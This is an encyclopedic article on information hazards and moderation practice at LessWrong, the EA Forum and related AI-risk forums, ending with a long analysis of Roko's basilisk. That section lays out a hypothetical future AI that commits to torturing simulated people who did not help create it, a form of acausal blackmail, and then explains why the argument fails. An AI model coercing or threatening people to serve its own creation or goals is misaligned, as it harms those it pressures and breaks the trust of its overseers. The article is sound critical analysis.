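# Information hazards and censorship in AI-risk discussion forums

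## The forums and what their moderators can do

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes very large harm, up to human extinction. People who discuss AI risk online have argued since 2010 about whether some ideas are too hazardous to post and whether moderators should delete them. The argument began on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, when its founder removed a post about a vengeful future AI, "Roko's basilisk", and banned further discussion of it. People have since had similar arguments about technical research that could help an attacker, talk of violence, and forum posts that end up in the training data of AI systems.

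### Who runs the forums and who reads them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opened LessWrong in February 2009. It grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Its declared subject is human rationality, and its interest in AI came from Yudkowsky. Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, owns and runs the site today. Anyone can read it, but posting requires an account. LessWrong's moderators write in the site's FAQ that the mailing list for the three or so posts they select each week had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, and that over half usually open the email. Of the 558 users who answered the site's 2023 survey, three quarters were cisgender men, most were between 25 and 35, and almost half lived in the United States.

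The same team launched the AI Alignment Forum in 2018 for researchers who work on making very powerful AI systems act in line with human values. According to the forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, a board with representatives of the major research organisations oversees important decisions, and in 2021 only 50 to 100 members could post without review. Hardly anyone becomes a member by applying, because the team prefers to choose people and invite them, as an administrator explained in the discussion of *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, a LessWrong post. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, as do the submissions its reviewers turn down, so the review process affects what appears on the Alignment Forum but not what the public can read.

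The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Many of them rank AI risk among the most pressing problems. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, runs the forum. Lizka, a former staff member, wrote much of the forum's guide to norms, and her successors have revised it. In August 2025 the guide listed five moderators and six advisers.

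Moderators of activist chat servers have little time to judge a message, because it scrolls out of sight within hours, whereas readers may find a forum post years later. One such server belongs to PauseAI, a protest movement that wants to halt the development of the most advanced AI systems until someone can show that they are safe. Joep Meindertsma founded the movement in Utrecht in May 2023, and it now has national chapters from Nigeria to Australia, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. PauseAI says in an outline of its structure that most of its coordination happens on Discord, a chat service where each group has its own "server" of channels. Anyone may join, under a principle that PauseAI calls "transparency by default". The server does not represent the whole movement, however. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, regards the public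 server as distinct from the channels in which her own organisation works.

### From a downvote to a ban

The mildest tool is voting, which is mostly up to readers. On LessWrong, a downvote means "I want to see less of this". Votes from users with high karma count for more. Karma is the running total of votes on everything a user has written. Posts with high scores stay near the top of the list for longer. The software also limits how often heavily downvoted users can post, and moderators can set these limits by hand or revoke a user's right to vote.

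Moderators also control where posts appear. LessWrong's moderators review every new post and reserve the front page for writing that is relevant to the site's main interests, will still matter in a few years and tries to explain rather than persuade. Everything else stays on the author's "personal blog", which readers can find through the archive, the author's profile or a checkbox on the homepage. The EA Forum treats posts for or against political candidates in the same way, and it generally keeps a new user's first post off the front page until an administrator has checked it. LessWrong's moderators can also hide a heated thread from the homepage feed of recent comments. They say they do not object to such discussions but would rather newcomers did not see them first.

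Newcomers face stricter moderation, and moderators can reject their contributions outright and move them to a public section for rejected content. In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, a 2023 announcement, the moderator Raemon defended higher barriers by comparing the site to a university, which can do advanced research because it does not admit everybody.

Moderators can also unlist a post, which keeps it online but lets only people with the link reach it. LessWrong's team came to this option in 2019 while explaining its rules on removing material. That year's site guide said moderators would remove spam, obvious criminal activity and, very sparingly, anything that put the site's mission, culture or values at serious risk in the long run. When a reader asked what the last category meant, a team member replied that they had discussed classes of posts they might want to take down but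 had not settled where the line was, and that they expected even to consider such a step extremely rarely. They preferred not to promise never to delete anything, because they could imagine cases in which they would regret that promise. After more thought, the team added that unlisting would probably meet most of their concerns, since people with the link could continue the discussion.

Another commenter defended the vague rules on the grounds that a precise list of punishable acts helps ill-meaning users find gaps in it. This is a good argument for rules against spammers. Precise rules about dangerous ideas have a further problem, because an exact description of a forbidden idea may reveal it. But vague rules leave honest authors to guess whether a post will count as a threat to the site's mission.

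LessWrong's moderators can delete a comment, usually with a public notice and a reason, or remove a whole thread without trace, usually with a private reason to the author. They describe removing a post as a measure for extremely severe cases, but the FAQ doesn't list what would qualify. The site automatically sends a deleted comment's contents to its author in a private message, and a removed post will most likely return to its author's drafts. The EA Forum's moderators also tell authors when they remove something, and are open to discussing whether a revised version could go up. Authors there can appeal through a form, although the guide describes the plan to have someone outside the moderation team review each appeal as unfinished.

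These assurances matter in a dispute about hazards because an author who still has the text can appeal, rewrite it or post it elsewhere. For the same reason, deleting a post from one site does little to contain an idea if its author is determined to spread it.

A topic ban forbids all discussion of a subject, including criticism of the idea. Unlike deletion, which removes one text that a moderator has read, a topic ban also covers texts that nobody has written yet, so a person who has found the flaw in a frightening argument may not publish the refutation. Yudkowsky's ban on the basilisk is the standard example. LessWrong's FAQ does not list topic bans among moderators' powers, though the reserve power over extreme cases is broad enough to permit one. Activist groups sometimes ban topics too. Stop AI, a protest group whose founders had earlier taken part in PauseAI, told a newcomer to its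 forum that speaking about violence would get him banned, according to a statement that Goldman quotes.

The last measure is a ban on the person. LessWrong's moderators generally start with a temporary ban for well-established users. Opening a new account to evade a ban is grounds for banning that account and possibly the old one. The EA Forum applies its restrictions to the person behind an account, and its moderators may explain a ban publicly even if the explanation risks revealing who is behind a pseudonym. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) mentions that removing a user's messages is a standard part of a ban on PauseAI's server.

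LessWrong also gives some of these powers to authors. An author with 50 karma can delete comments under their own personal posts and bar particular users from commenting there; for front-page posts the threshold is 2,000. The author must first announce a moderation style, and the harshest, "Reign of Terror", allows them to delete anything they find annoying or counterproductive. Discord requires the moderators of public servers to enforce the company's own guidelines, and it can also act without them. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Discord banned the man accused of the April 2026 attack on the home of Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for "off-platform behavior".

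### Four ways to keep an idea quiet

People on these forums use the word "censorship" loosely, and Yudkowsky uses it for what moderators do. Suppose a researcher finds a reliable way around the safeguards of a widely used AI model. The government could make it a crime to publish the method. A forum could delete her post. She could keep the method to herself because she and her colleagues think it wrong to publish such things. Or her employer could hold her to a confidentiality agreement. The public doesn't see the method in any of these cases, but who decides is different each time, and so is what she can do about it.

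A state can censor an author anywhere within its reach and punish her with a fine or prison. A forum's moderators control one site, and the worst they can do is ban her from it. With self-restraint, the decision is made by the author, who knows the work best but may also be the person most eager to publish it. Colleagues can disapprove, but nobody can enforce anything. An employer's secrecy rules bind only people who agreed to them, usually in return for a salary. These rules are also the hardest for outsiders to criticise, since outsiders seldom learn that there was anything to publish. An argument against one of these restrictions does not automatically count against the others. Objections to state power over speech, for example, do not show that a website has to host every post. A forum can also choose its content badly, even though it has the right to choose.

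The first two are harder to separate in practice than in principle. One LessWrong commenter has pointed to many soft forms of censorship, such as a library declining to buy a book or a major publisher leaving it to a minor one. Such measures are tolerable because readers have other libraries. How far that holds for a forum depends on how much of its field's discussion takes place there. The founders of the Alignment Forum hoped it would become their field's archive and library.

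### Free speech and the well-kept garden

Moderators and their critics draw on two older lines of thought. The first treats free speech as a safeguard against error. John Stuart Mill made the classic case for it in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that anyone who silences an opinion assumes he cannot be mistaken, and that even a false opinion is useful because people who never have to answer it forget why they believe the truth. Some LessWrong users similarly oppose letting authors ban commenters because they think such bans remove criticism and leave everyone with a less accurate picture of the world.

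Yudkowsky put the opposing case in "Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism", dated 21 April 2009 on GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong, when the site was less than three months old. He argued that a forum attracts thoughtful people because the conversation is good. Then a fool arrives, and the regulars feel obliged to correct him until the conversation revolves around him. The members with the highest standards and the best alternatives leave first, which lowers the quality further. Fewer good newcomers arrive, and the next fool meets less resistance. Yudkowsky thought communities let this happen because they see deletion as a sin against free inquiry, a view they learned from universities, where fees and grades keep fools out before anyone has to be silenced. He also blamed an egalitarian instinct to stop any leader from gaining too much power. He wanted moderators to act early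 and readers to downvote without agonising. He considered abusive moderators rarer than the accusations suggest, and thought members who met one could leave.

The essay rests on its author's memories of Usenet, mailing lists and other forums, and people with different experiences draw different lessons. A participant in the discussion of *Discourse Norms*, a LessWrong post against bullying by moderators, had mostly seen communities ruined by users who downvoted whatever they disagreed with and by moderators who helped their friends. In the thread *Meta deletion policy*, the owner of a mailing list called everything-list reported that it had run without trouble for about a decade with no moderation policy beyond blocking spam and the odd stray message. This case shows that decay is not inevitable, but it does not refute Yudkowsky, because a specialist mailing list may never attract the crowd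 he feared. Nobody in these exchanges counted how many forums decayed and how many did not.

LessWrong's present management agrees with the garden essay. Its head moderator, who posts as habryka, relied on the essay in 2025 in a dispute that ended with the ban of a long-standing user. He argued that every forum with a functioning culture already excludes nearly all possible positions, and that its first task is to keep the signal-to-noise ratio high. An opponent replied that a rule against "social punishment" would also deter honest negative opinions, especially if nobody could tell where the moderators drew the line. He added that leaving is a serious matter for someone who has spent fifteen years on the site and knows of no comparable place. *LW Moderation* (Raemon and Ravid, 2020) is an index of such arguments. The announcement of the 2025 ban drew 379 comments.

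Neither tradition was made for information hazards. Yudkowsky was writing about fools, whose comments any competent reader can recognise and vote down. A hazardous post may be true and well argued, and it may come from one of the site's best contributors. Readers cannot vote on it without reading it, which is what the vote would be meant to prevent. Mill explained why people should hear opinions that may be mistaken, but his argument gives much less guidance about correct instructions for hurting someone. If such a post is to come down, somebody has to decide for people who have not seen it and cannot check the decision. That leaves open who may decide this and on what grounds.

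## What an information hazard is

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" while working at Oxford. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as "a risk that arises from the dissemination or the potential dissemination of (true) information". The information may cause harm directly or help someone else cause it. The term is older than LessWrong's quarrel over the basilisk, which began in 2010. Bostrom's 2009 draft of the paper defines it in almost the same words.

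Bostrom wanted to catalogue and name the various ways in which true information hurts people, and he left aside how common or serious those harms are. He observed that most people favour the spread of knowledge in general but accept many exceptions. Courts shield jurors from some facts, journals hide the names of reviewers, and doctors running a drug trial don't tell patients whether they got the placebo.

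### Reading the definition

Bostrom's definition covers only harms from true information. Falsehoods also hurt people, such as when someone wrongly believes a carcinogenic drug is safe, but he set these harms aside and noted that many of them are obvious.

Michael Aird thought that many people who used the term "information hazard" had not read Bostrom's 34-page paper, and that some of them misused the term. He tried to clear up the confusion in *What are information hazards?* (2020), written for Convergence Analysis, a group that studies threats to humanity's survival and long-term future. One mistake is to assume that an information hazard must lead to harm. Aird argued that a researcher who publishes a paper on a possibly dangerous technology creates an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe, because people have to judge the risk in advance from what they know. A commenter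 compared this to firing a revolver with one loaded chamber, which is dangerous even when the gun does not go off, and Aird agreed.

The harm can also be small, though people tend to assume it must be enormous. Aird found the concept most useful for catastrophes, but Bostrom's list includes a "spoiler hazard". Bostrom gives the example of his father, who used to avoid the news so that he could watch a repeat of a football match in suspense, and his grandfather, who had seen the match live and could never resist dropping hints.

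Calling something an information hazard doesn't settle whether to hide it, and thinking it does is the most serious mistake a moderator can make about the term. Bostrom defined the term by harm alone, without counting benefits. As Aird told a reader, information can pose a risk of harm and still be worth sharing, because the harm may never come or the benefits may exceed it. A chemistry textbook may well qualify as an information hazard, but schools are right to keep it. The EA Forum's topic page on information hazards treats suppression as a separate question. The answer depends partly on moral views, such as whether knowledge is good in itself, and partly on what suppression would achieve in practice.

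Everyday definitions are looser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes information hazards as "information that may be harmful to share", which leaves out the word "true". LessWrong's topic page keeps "true", but both definitions apply the term to the information rather than to the risk. (The page also asks users to discuss the phenomenon there without posting actual hazards.) The distinction between information and risk affects how people argue. Deleting a post seems the obvious cure if the post is the hazard, but if the hazard is a risk, there may be several ways to reduce it, including some that leave the post up.

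### Kinds of hazard that forums meet

Bostrom sorted hazards by how information passes between people and by the kind of harm it causes. Jessica Taylor, in *'Infohazard' is a predominantly conflict-theoretic concept* (2021), counted 33 types in his paper, many of which have little to do with forums.

A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, the blueprint of a bomb or, on an AI forum, a working script that defeats a model's safeguards. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Once physicists have the idea of using fission in a bomb, a capable team can work out the rest, and sometimes knowing that somebody has succeeded is enough. A post can therefore pose an idea hazard even after its author has removed all the numbers and code.

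An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a particularly potent idea that is already public. As Bostrom pointed out, attackers still have to search for such ideas. There are countless ways to do harm, so a person who picks out the most promising ones saves an attacker much of the work. Defenders are especially prone to do this because they study the worst weaknesses and then discuss them.

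In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, read most of a book on biological and chemical weapons and wrote to a colleague that his side had noticed such weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about how easily people could make them from simple materials. The two men started a weapons programme the next month with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, according to the Combating Terrorism Center (2010), a research centre at the US military academy at West Point. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives an older example. When Western powers renounced biological weapons at Geneva, Japan learned that they thought such weapons useful, and it went on to develop and use its own in the Second World War. Al-Zawahiri's message is good evidence that public warnings can give an enemy ideas, but weaker evidence of actual harm, since a programme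 on that budget was unlikely to get far.

A template hazard comes from an example that other people copy, often without noticing. Bostrom's examples are firms that imitate a rival's organisation and people who pick up bad habits from the company they keep. Newcomers to a forum learn what is normal there from high-scoring posts, so a popular post written with contempt may spread its tone further than its argument. A signalling hazard comes from what a message reveals about its sender. Some topics attract cranks, and Bostrom worried that the ablest researchers avoid those topics for fear of looking like cranks themselves, leaving important subjects unstudied. AI-risk forums have reason to care about this because outsiders may know them only through their strangest threads.

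These categories describe how information travels. Bostrom's other scheme classifies hazards by the harm they cause, and the reader's state of mind matters more in it. His example of a psychological reaction hazard is a dying mother whose only son has been killed in a distant war. She will spend her last days in despair if the letter telling her arrives quickly, and die in peace if it arrives late. Bostrom does not conclude that the letter should come late, because she may need to change her will, and on some accounts of a good life it is bad for her to be ignorant of what she cares about most. A well-argued forecast of human extinction poses the same sort of hazard to an anxious reader, and it is similarly unclear whether that reader would be better off not knowing.

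Distraction and temptation hazards are usually milder. For example, an advertising jingle stuck in someone's head can distract him from work, or a loving description of a great wine can tempt a recovering alcoholic.

An ideological hazard arises when information combines with a person's false beliefs or gaps in knowledge and leads them toward harm. Bostrom imagined a man called Bob who believes a scripture completely and will do whatever it commands, but doesn't know that it commands him to drink sea water. Telling him gives him true information about the text that may make him ill. Similarly, an accurate forum post about AI risk can lead a reader to do something foolish if they have a false idea of what would help, while other readers of the same post do not.

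### Harm to the reader and harm to others

A hazard to the reader harms the person who learns the information, as with the letter to the dying mother, while a hazard to others harms third parties when somebody uses the information, as with the pathogen's sequence. Bostrom named neither group, and Aird found that some people thought "information hazard" meant only harm to the reader.

People have proposed new words to fix this. Ray (2020), in *A point of clarification on infohazard terminology*, suggested "cognitohazard", a word from horror fiction, for information that harms whoever knows it, and wanted to keep "infohazard" in Bostrom's broad sense. Yudkowsky's *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* (2022) proposed the reverse, keeping "infohazard" for cases in which a person would say "Don't tell me that" and calling information that endangers society an "exfohazard".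 He worried that "infohazard" had acquired mystical connotations from the stranger cases, and that people would come to associate these with ordinary dangerous secrets. One commenter objected that people in biodefence already used the broad sense, as Lewis and colleagues do. Neither proposal has settled the matter, so forum readers have to work out which sense a writer intends.

The distinction determines whether the reader wants the same thing as the moderator. Someone who hasn't finished a novel wants to avoid learning the ending, so a warning is enough to help her. Yudkowsky's example of the other kind is a cheap way to make nuclear weapons from household materials. The average person might gain from knowing the method, since he could sell it, but everyone is worse off if everyone knows it. A warning label would not stop a buyer and might help him find it.

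Hazards to the reader are also harder to explain, because a standard result in decision theory appears to rule them out. Taylor set out the proof. Suppose a person has to choose an action *a* without knowing the state of the world, and she picks the one with the highest expected utility, *u*. Now let her make some observation *o* before she chooses. Her prospects become the average, over everything she might observe, of the best she can do in each case:

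Σₒ P(o) · maxₐ E[u(a) | o] ≥ maxₐ E[u(a)]

The left side can't be smaller than the right because she can always ignore the observation and do what she would have done without it. A particular truth may still mislead her, but making the observation cannot leave her worse off in expectation.

The proof assumes that knowledge affects her only through her choices, but people can also grieve or lose sleep over what they know. It also assumes that nobody else reacts to what she knows. Bostrom gives the example of Stalin's wife, whose apparent suicide the authorities attributed to appendicitis. Two doctors who refused to sign the false certificate were later sentenced to death in a supposedly unrelated trial. Blackmail is another of his examples, since a victim who hasn't heard the threat cannot give in to it. Roko's basilisk also depends on the victim knowing about the threat.

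Taylor looked for a case in which people who share a goal all suffer from learning something. Alice and Bob want to meet but can't communicate, and the only café they both know is Carol's, so they meet there. Then they both see a billboard for Derek's café, which is just as good, and they may end up in different places. She was not satisfied with the example, because it works only if the cafés are about equally good. If one is clearly better, Alice and Bob will both choose it.

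### Four hard cases

Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so a false argument on a forum is not an information hazard, however much distress it causes. Bostrom does count the true fact that a scripture commands people to drink sea water, although the command itself is presumably false. But if a moderator likewise counted the true facts that a frightening argument exists and that people find it convincing, every falsehood would qualify and the word "true" would exclude nothing. It is better to admit that false arguments can hurt people and to treat them as false arguments. Somebody can then explain the mistake, a remedy that does not exist for a pathogen's genome and that a topic ban prevents.

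A true but embarrassing fact falls within the definition. If a user shows that a forum's administrator has taken money from a company whose products the forum discusses, the post qualifies because Bostrom's list includes an "embarrassment hazard", which covers distress and damage to reputation. He did not consider such hazards trivial, and cited a study that found evidence that members of the committee that sets US interest rates voiced less dissent after the Federal Reserve began to publish detailed transcripts of their meetings. But he also wrote that it is sometimes right to harm people, and that information that helps the police catch a criminal is a hazard only from the criminal's point of view. Likewise, the post is a hazard only from the administrator's point of view. Anyone who calls a post an information hazard should be able to say whom it endangers and why that person deserves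 protection.

A post that gathers every published weakness of a country's power grid can pose an attention hazard, even though each item is already public. The size of the hazard depends on who is reading, so the familiar reply that "it's all public anyway" can be right for some audiences and wrong for others. Lewis and colleagues argue that when attackers are few and sophisticated, they probably already know the easily discovered weaknesses, and sharing these widely mainly helps defenders. But where there are many unsophisticated attackers, even an easy discovery may be more than most of them could manage alone. Lewis and colleagues would also consider how much the information adds to what is widely available, and how much other information an attacker still lacks.

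The definition is hardest to apply to speculative ideas, such as an untested design for a more capable AI or an argument that a future AI could blackmail people who think about it. Such an idea can be an information hazard only if it is right. Nobody can tell whether it is right until somebody has examined it, so the definition cannot guide the people who need it most. In *Infohazards vs Fork Hazards* (2023), Jim Babcock argued that such ideas are far more common than information known to be hazardous, and proposed calling them "infohazardous if true".

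Babcock thought there was a case for silence whether an idea was false or hazardous, since it is at least mildly bad to spread a false idea and bad to spread a hazardous one. He also noticed that when someone declines to discuss an idea that is probably wrong, other people conclude that he believes it. Some then start to believe it themselves, and others think him a fool. Babcock had seen both reactions to the basilisk, and he had seen people mistake caution about AI designs for credulity.

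His observation about onlookers is more convincing than his case for silence. People often find out that an idea is false by discussing it, and once many of them have heard it, a refutation is worth having. A better reason for caution came from a commenter, who noted that a false idea can do some of the same damage as a true one. The Northwest Passage that European explorers hoped for did not exist, but it drew many expeditions into the Arctic, and a technique for improving AI that turns out not to work might similarly inspire others to try. (The failed expeditions did at least produce better maps, as someone pointed out in reply.)

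One could broaden Bostrom's definition by letting "risk" cover doubt about whether an idea is true as well as whether it will do harm. Aird's advice to judge hazards in advance gives some support to this reading. But anyone could then warn about an idea without showing that there is any truth to it.

Aird coined the term "potential information hazard" for cases in which nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, but the possibility is worth bearing in mind. He thought it unhelpful, for example, to label all biological research an information hazard. On the EA Forum, a reader of the Convergence Analysis post had wondered whether the concept of an information hazard would cover all basic research and become vacuous. The reader welcomed the new term and suggested estimating how far a piece of research is from any concrete risk.

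The term lets an author ask for a second opinion without claiming to hold something dangerous. It does not solve the problem of speculative ideas, because it concerns how much reason there is to expect harm, whereas a speculative idea is one that may not be true. An argument about blackmail by a future AI can describe the victim's fate in detail and still be nonsense, while a result in basic biology can be certainly true even though nobody knows how to hurt people with it. A moderator who receives a report of an "infohazard" therefore needs to ask whether the idea is true as well as how much reason there is to expect harm from it.

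### Bostrom on policy and abuse

Bostrom considered a proper analysis of policy beyond the scope of his paper, but he offered some advice. "In many cases, the best response is no response", he wrote, by which he meant carrying on as though the hazard did not exist. The benefits of information may be so large that people still produce and share too little of it, even after fully accounting for the hazards, and ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge. When action is needed, people can put less effort into finding or spreading a certain kind of information instead of banning it. When the danger lies in partial information, as with some ideological hazards, the best response may be to supply more. Bob would be safer if someone also explained to him that the scripture can be wrong.

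He also warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the idea is valuable. His example was Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, in his view a rather dull book, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues see the same danger in public rows over whether a scientific paper should have been published, since bad actors learn from these rows which methods the experts fear.

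Bostrom did not choose between deciding field by field which knowledge to promote and committing generally to free inquiry. He wrote that perhaps the strongest reason to allow no exceptions to free inquiry is that norms of truthfulness are fragile, and people who see others making convenient exceptions may stop following the norms themselves. He noticed that this argument for free inquiry oddly relies on a risk from spreading true information, which he called "norm hazard".

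Bostrom warned that policies to restrict information have often been abused to serve special interests. He quoted an essay on military secrecy by Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to deeper secrets brings status among insiders, which gives them a personal motive to see publication as a threat. Bostrom concluded that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders say their dealings need protection from scrutiny.

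Taylor took this suspicion further. She classed 12 of Bostrom's 33 types as plainly adversarial and found adversarial situations among the examples of another five. She concluded that talk of information hazards usually points to a conflict of interest, though she conceded that the count proves little, because Bostrom may have picked unrepresentative examples. She was most wary of people who withhold information from someone for that person's own good. That person can't easily tell whether the motive is kindness or self-interest, because the withheld information may be exactly what they need to judge it. Cult leaders, for example, often avoid accountability by telling followers that they are not yet ready for some truth.

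This objection applies mostly to information that could harm the reader. A moderator who removes instructions for a weapon does not claim to be acting for the would-be attacker's benefit. But because other users cannot check what he removed, he can also hide things that merely embarrass him.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, sees the same danger in research, where an exception for information hazards could become "a cover for selective opacity". As a safeguard, Navaie proposes a committee that includes people from outside the project. Its members would sign a form stating who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale, and setting a date or condition for reconsidering the restriction. A public log would name the members and describe in general terms what they had withheld. A forum's volunteers could hardly convene a committee for every doubtful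 post, but they could answer the same questions in a few lines.

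## Roko's basilisk and the LessWrong ban

On 23 July 2010, a respected LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument that a benevolent future AI might torture people who knew how important it was to build it but gave too little money to help. He thought readers who understood the argument were among the most likely victims. Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours and banned the subject for five years.

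On these forums, a basilisk is an idea or image that supposedly harms anyone who takes it in. The term comes from David Langford's story "BLIT" (1988), in which a man paints a deadly image on walls. According to a 2021 copy of RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, a reader commenting on Roko's post compared its idea to a basilisk, and another user coined the phrase "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011. RationalWiki is a sceptics' wiki that is openly contemptuous of LessWrong, but its article preserves texts that LessWrong deleted.

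### Playing against a copy of oneself

Roko relied on decision theory, the study of rational choice, whose best-known puzzle is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, each gets $10, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, getting $15 instead of $10 if the other cooperates and $1 instead of nothing if the other defects. But if both reason this way, each gets $1 instead of the $10 they would get by both cooperating.

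Suppose the opponent is an exact copy of the player. Both will make the same choice, so they will each get $10 if they cooperate or $1 if they defect, and cooperating is plainly better. Yet causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists, recommends defecting, because an agent who follows it considers only what her choice causes, and her choice does not cause the copy's.

Yudkowsky proposed an alternative called timeless decision theory. An agent who follows it chooses as if she were determining the result of her reasoning everywhere it takes place, including in a copy of her or in the mind of someone who predicts her accurately. Two such agents will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if it is common knowledge between them that both reason this way. They can do so without communicating, even if they live centuries apart. LessWrong users call this "acausal trade". But Yudkowsky's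 paper left the formal version of the theory for later, so nobody could prove how such an agent would respond to a threat.

In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor offers a person two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if the predictor expected her to take that box alone, and nothing if it expected her to take both. A follower of causal decision theory takes both because the money is already there or not, and usually leaves with $1,000. A follower of timeless decision theory takes only the second box and usually leaves with $1 million.

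### From trade to blackmail

The same reasoning seems to allow for threats. Suppose a woman today has read the complete source code of a machine that somebody will certainly build in a hundred years. The code shows that the machine will do things she likes if she leaves it a large sum of money, and things she hates if she does not. She has a reason to pay even though the machine doesn't exist yet and has never contacted her. This is acausal blackmail, a supposed threat that works only because the victim predicts it.

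Roko's basilisk is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the human predicts what the machine will later choose. A machine that followed causal decision theory could not blackmail her, because she would see in its code that it would not waste resources on punishing a past choice.

Roko applied this to the AI that many LessWrong users hoped for. His argument needs five premises:

1. People succeed in building a superintelligent AI with good aims. Roko had in mind "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would pursue what humanity would want on reflection.
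2. The AI cares about the total good, so it will be cruel to a few people if many others benefit. About 150,000 people die every day, and it could have saved many of them by arriving sooner.
3. It follows something like timeless decision theory, so it will carry out a punishment for the sake of the effect that the prospect had on people in the past.
4. Some people alive now can predict this, chiefly those who know about AI risk and have thought about the argument.
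5. The AI can make them suffer for it. If they have died, it can simulate them, and they care now about what will happen to the simulation.

Roko concluded that the AI might have committed itself to punishing everyone who knew about threats to humanity's existence but didn't give all their disposable income to reduce them. He added that people who gave more out of fear would only make the AI more likely to punish them. He admitted that the punishment would be unjust, but in an "oh-so-very utilitarian" way.

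Roko meant this as an argument against building such an AI. A commenter objected that threats of torture would bring the Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's organisation was then called, a mob with pitchforks rather than donations. Roko replied that he was on the mob's side. He wanted to replace coherent extrapolated volition with a design that could not punish people who were trying to reduce the risk.

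Roko argued that if people build this AI, it will torture some of them, and he concluded that nobody should build it. Many later accounts instead present the basilisk as a reason to donate. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (Bensinger, 2015) traces the mistake to a confusion about conditionals. Someone who accepts Roko's conditional can conclude either that they had better obey the AI or, as Roko did, that nobody should build it.

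The post also gave frightened donors some advice, which supplied its title, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality. Roko suggested buying a lottery ticket and firmly committing to donate the winnings, so that some version of the buyer would become a billionaire and fulfil the bargain. When a reader asked whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure". The scheme makes sense only as a way of satisfying the blackmailer cheaply, so the donation reading is wrong about Roko's purpose, though it has some basis in the post.

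### Where the argument fails

Yudkowsky did not believe that a benevolent AI would behave like this. Torture and blackmail violate ordinary human values, so an AI built to pursue those values would not use either. He put the probability at about zero, and wrote that he would build a different design if he expected one to behave this way. This argument applies to Roko's AI, but not to a hostile AI that makes the same threat.

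The most common objection on LessWrong was that the AI would have no reason to carry out the punishment. Once the AI exists, the donations have either helped or not, and torturing people would use resources without changing the past. This objection is decisive if the AI follows causal decision theory. But Yudkowsky pointed out in 2014 that most of the reasons for thinking that rational agents can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma are also reasons to doubt it. Readers who had accepted his decision theory could not simply return to causal decision theory to dismiss the threat.

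They had better replies, and a little algebra shows how these work. Let *G* be the value to the AI of a person's help, and *C* the cost of punishing someone. Suppose that a person helps with probability *p* if the future AI is the kind that punishes, and with probability *q* if it is not. Then the AI's expected gain from being the punishing kind is

(p − q) · G − (1 − p) · C

The first part is the extra help the threat produces, and the second is what the AI loses by punishing people who refuse. The threat can benefit the AI only if *p* is greater than *q*, which means people's behaviour has to depend on what the AI will really do.

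People know far too little about future AIs for the basilisk's threat to work. In Newcomb's problem the predictor is almost infallible, but here a human has to predict a superintelligence, which RationalWiki compares to an ant modelling a human. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become a victim even if they tried. Someone who donates because a forum post frightened them would have donated whether or not the future AI would carry out the threat, so the AI gains nothing by punishing anyone. It would much prefer people to believe the threat without having to carry it out. To rule out such a bluff, the victim would need very detailed knowledge of the AI.

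If people refuse to give in to blackmail whatever they predict, *p* again equals *q*, and the AI can only lose by making the threat. Yudkowsky recommended this in his first reply to Roko, writing that the obvious solution was to accept all mutually beneficial acausal trades and ignore all acausal blackmail. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai developed after Yudkowsky's own decision theory, fits this advice well. Its followers choose the best general policy rather than the best single act, and being known never to give in makes a person a poor target for blackmail.

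Yudkowsky has given an example of such a policy, though in a discussion of commitments rather than of the basilisk. Two people have $10 to divide, and both get nothing if they can't agree. The first thinks $5 each is fair, but the second announces that she will accept no less than $6. The first then agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6, so on average she gets slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5. She gains nothing by demanding more, however early or firmly she commits to it. Nobody has turned this into a general theorem. An agent who can bind herself to keep a promise can also bind herself to carry out a threat that would harm her too, and decision theorists have not proved which agents are safe from blackmail.

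The argument also depends on singling out one AI from a vast number of possible ones. Philosophers make the same objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. They point out that another god might punish those who believe for that reason. Yudkowsky noted in the original discussion that an AI with the opposite demands was just as easy to imagine, and Roko compared the argument to Pascal's in 2020. A commenter under Bensinger's post imagined competing AIs that offered better terms than the basilisk, promising paradise for one cent. Another replied that the AI that lied would probably win. The anthropologist Beth Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018) also discusses the likeness and treats the basilisk as implicit religion, meaning commitments that take a religious form without belonging to a religion.

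Finally, the simulation has to matter to the person it copies. Yudkowsky holds that an exact copy of someone is that person, and many of the readers upset by the basilisk seem to have agreed. People who regard the copy as someone else may pity it, but they have no selfish reason to obey. The AI would also need to reconstruct people long dead from information that may no longer exist.

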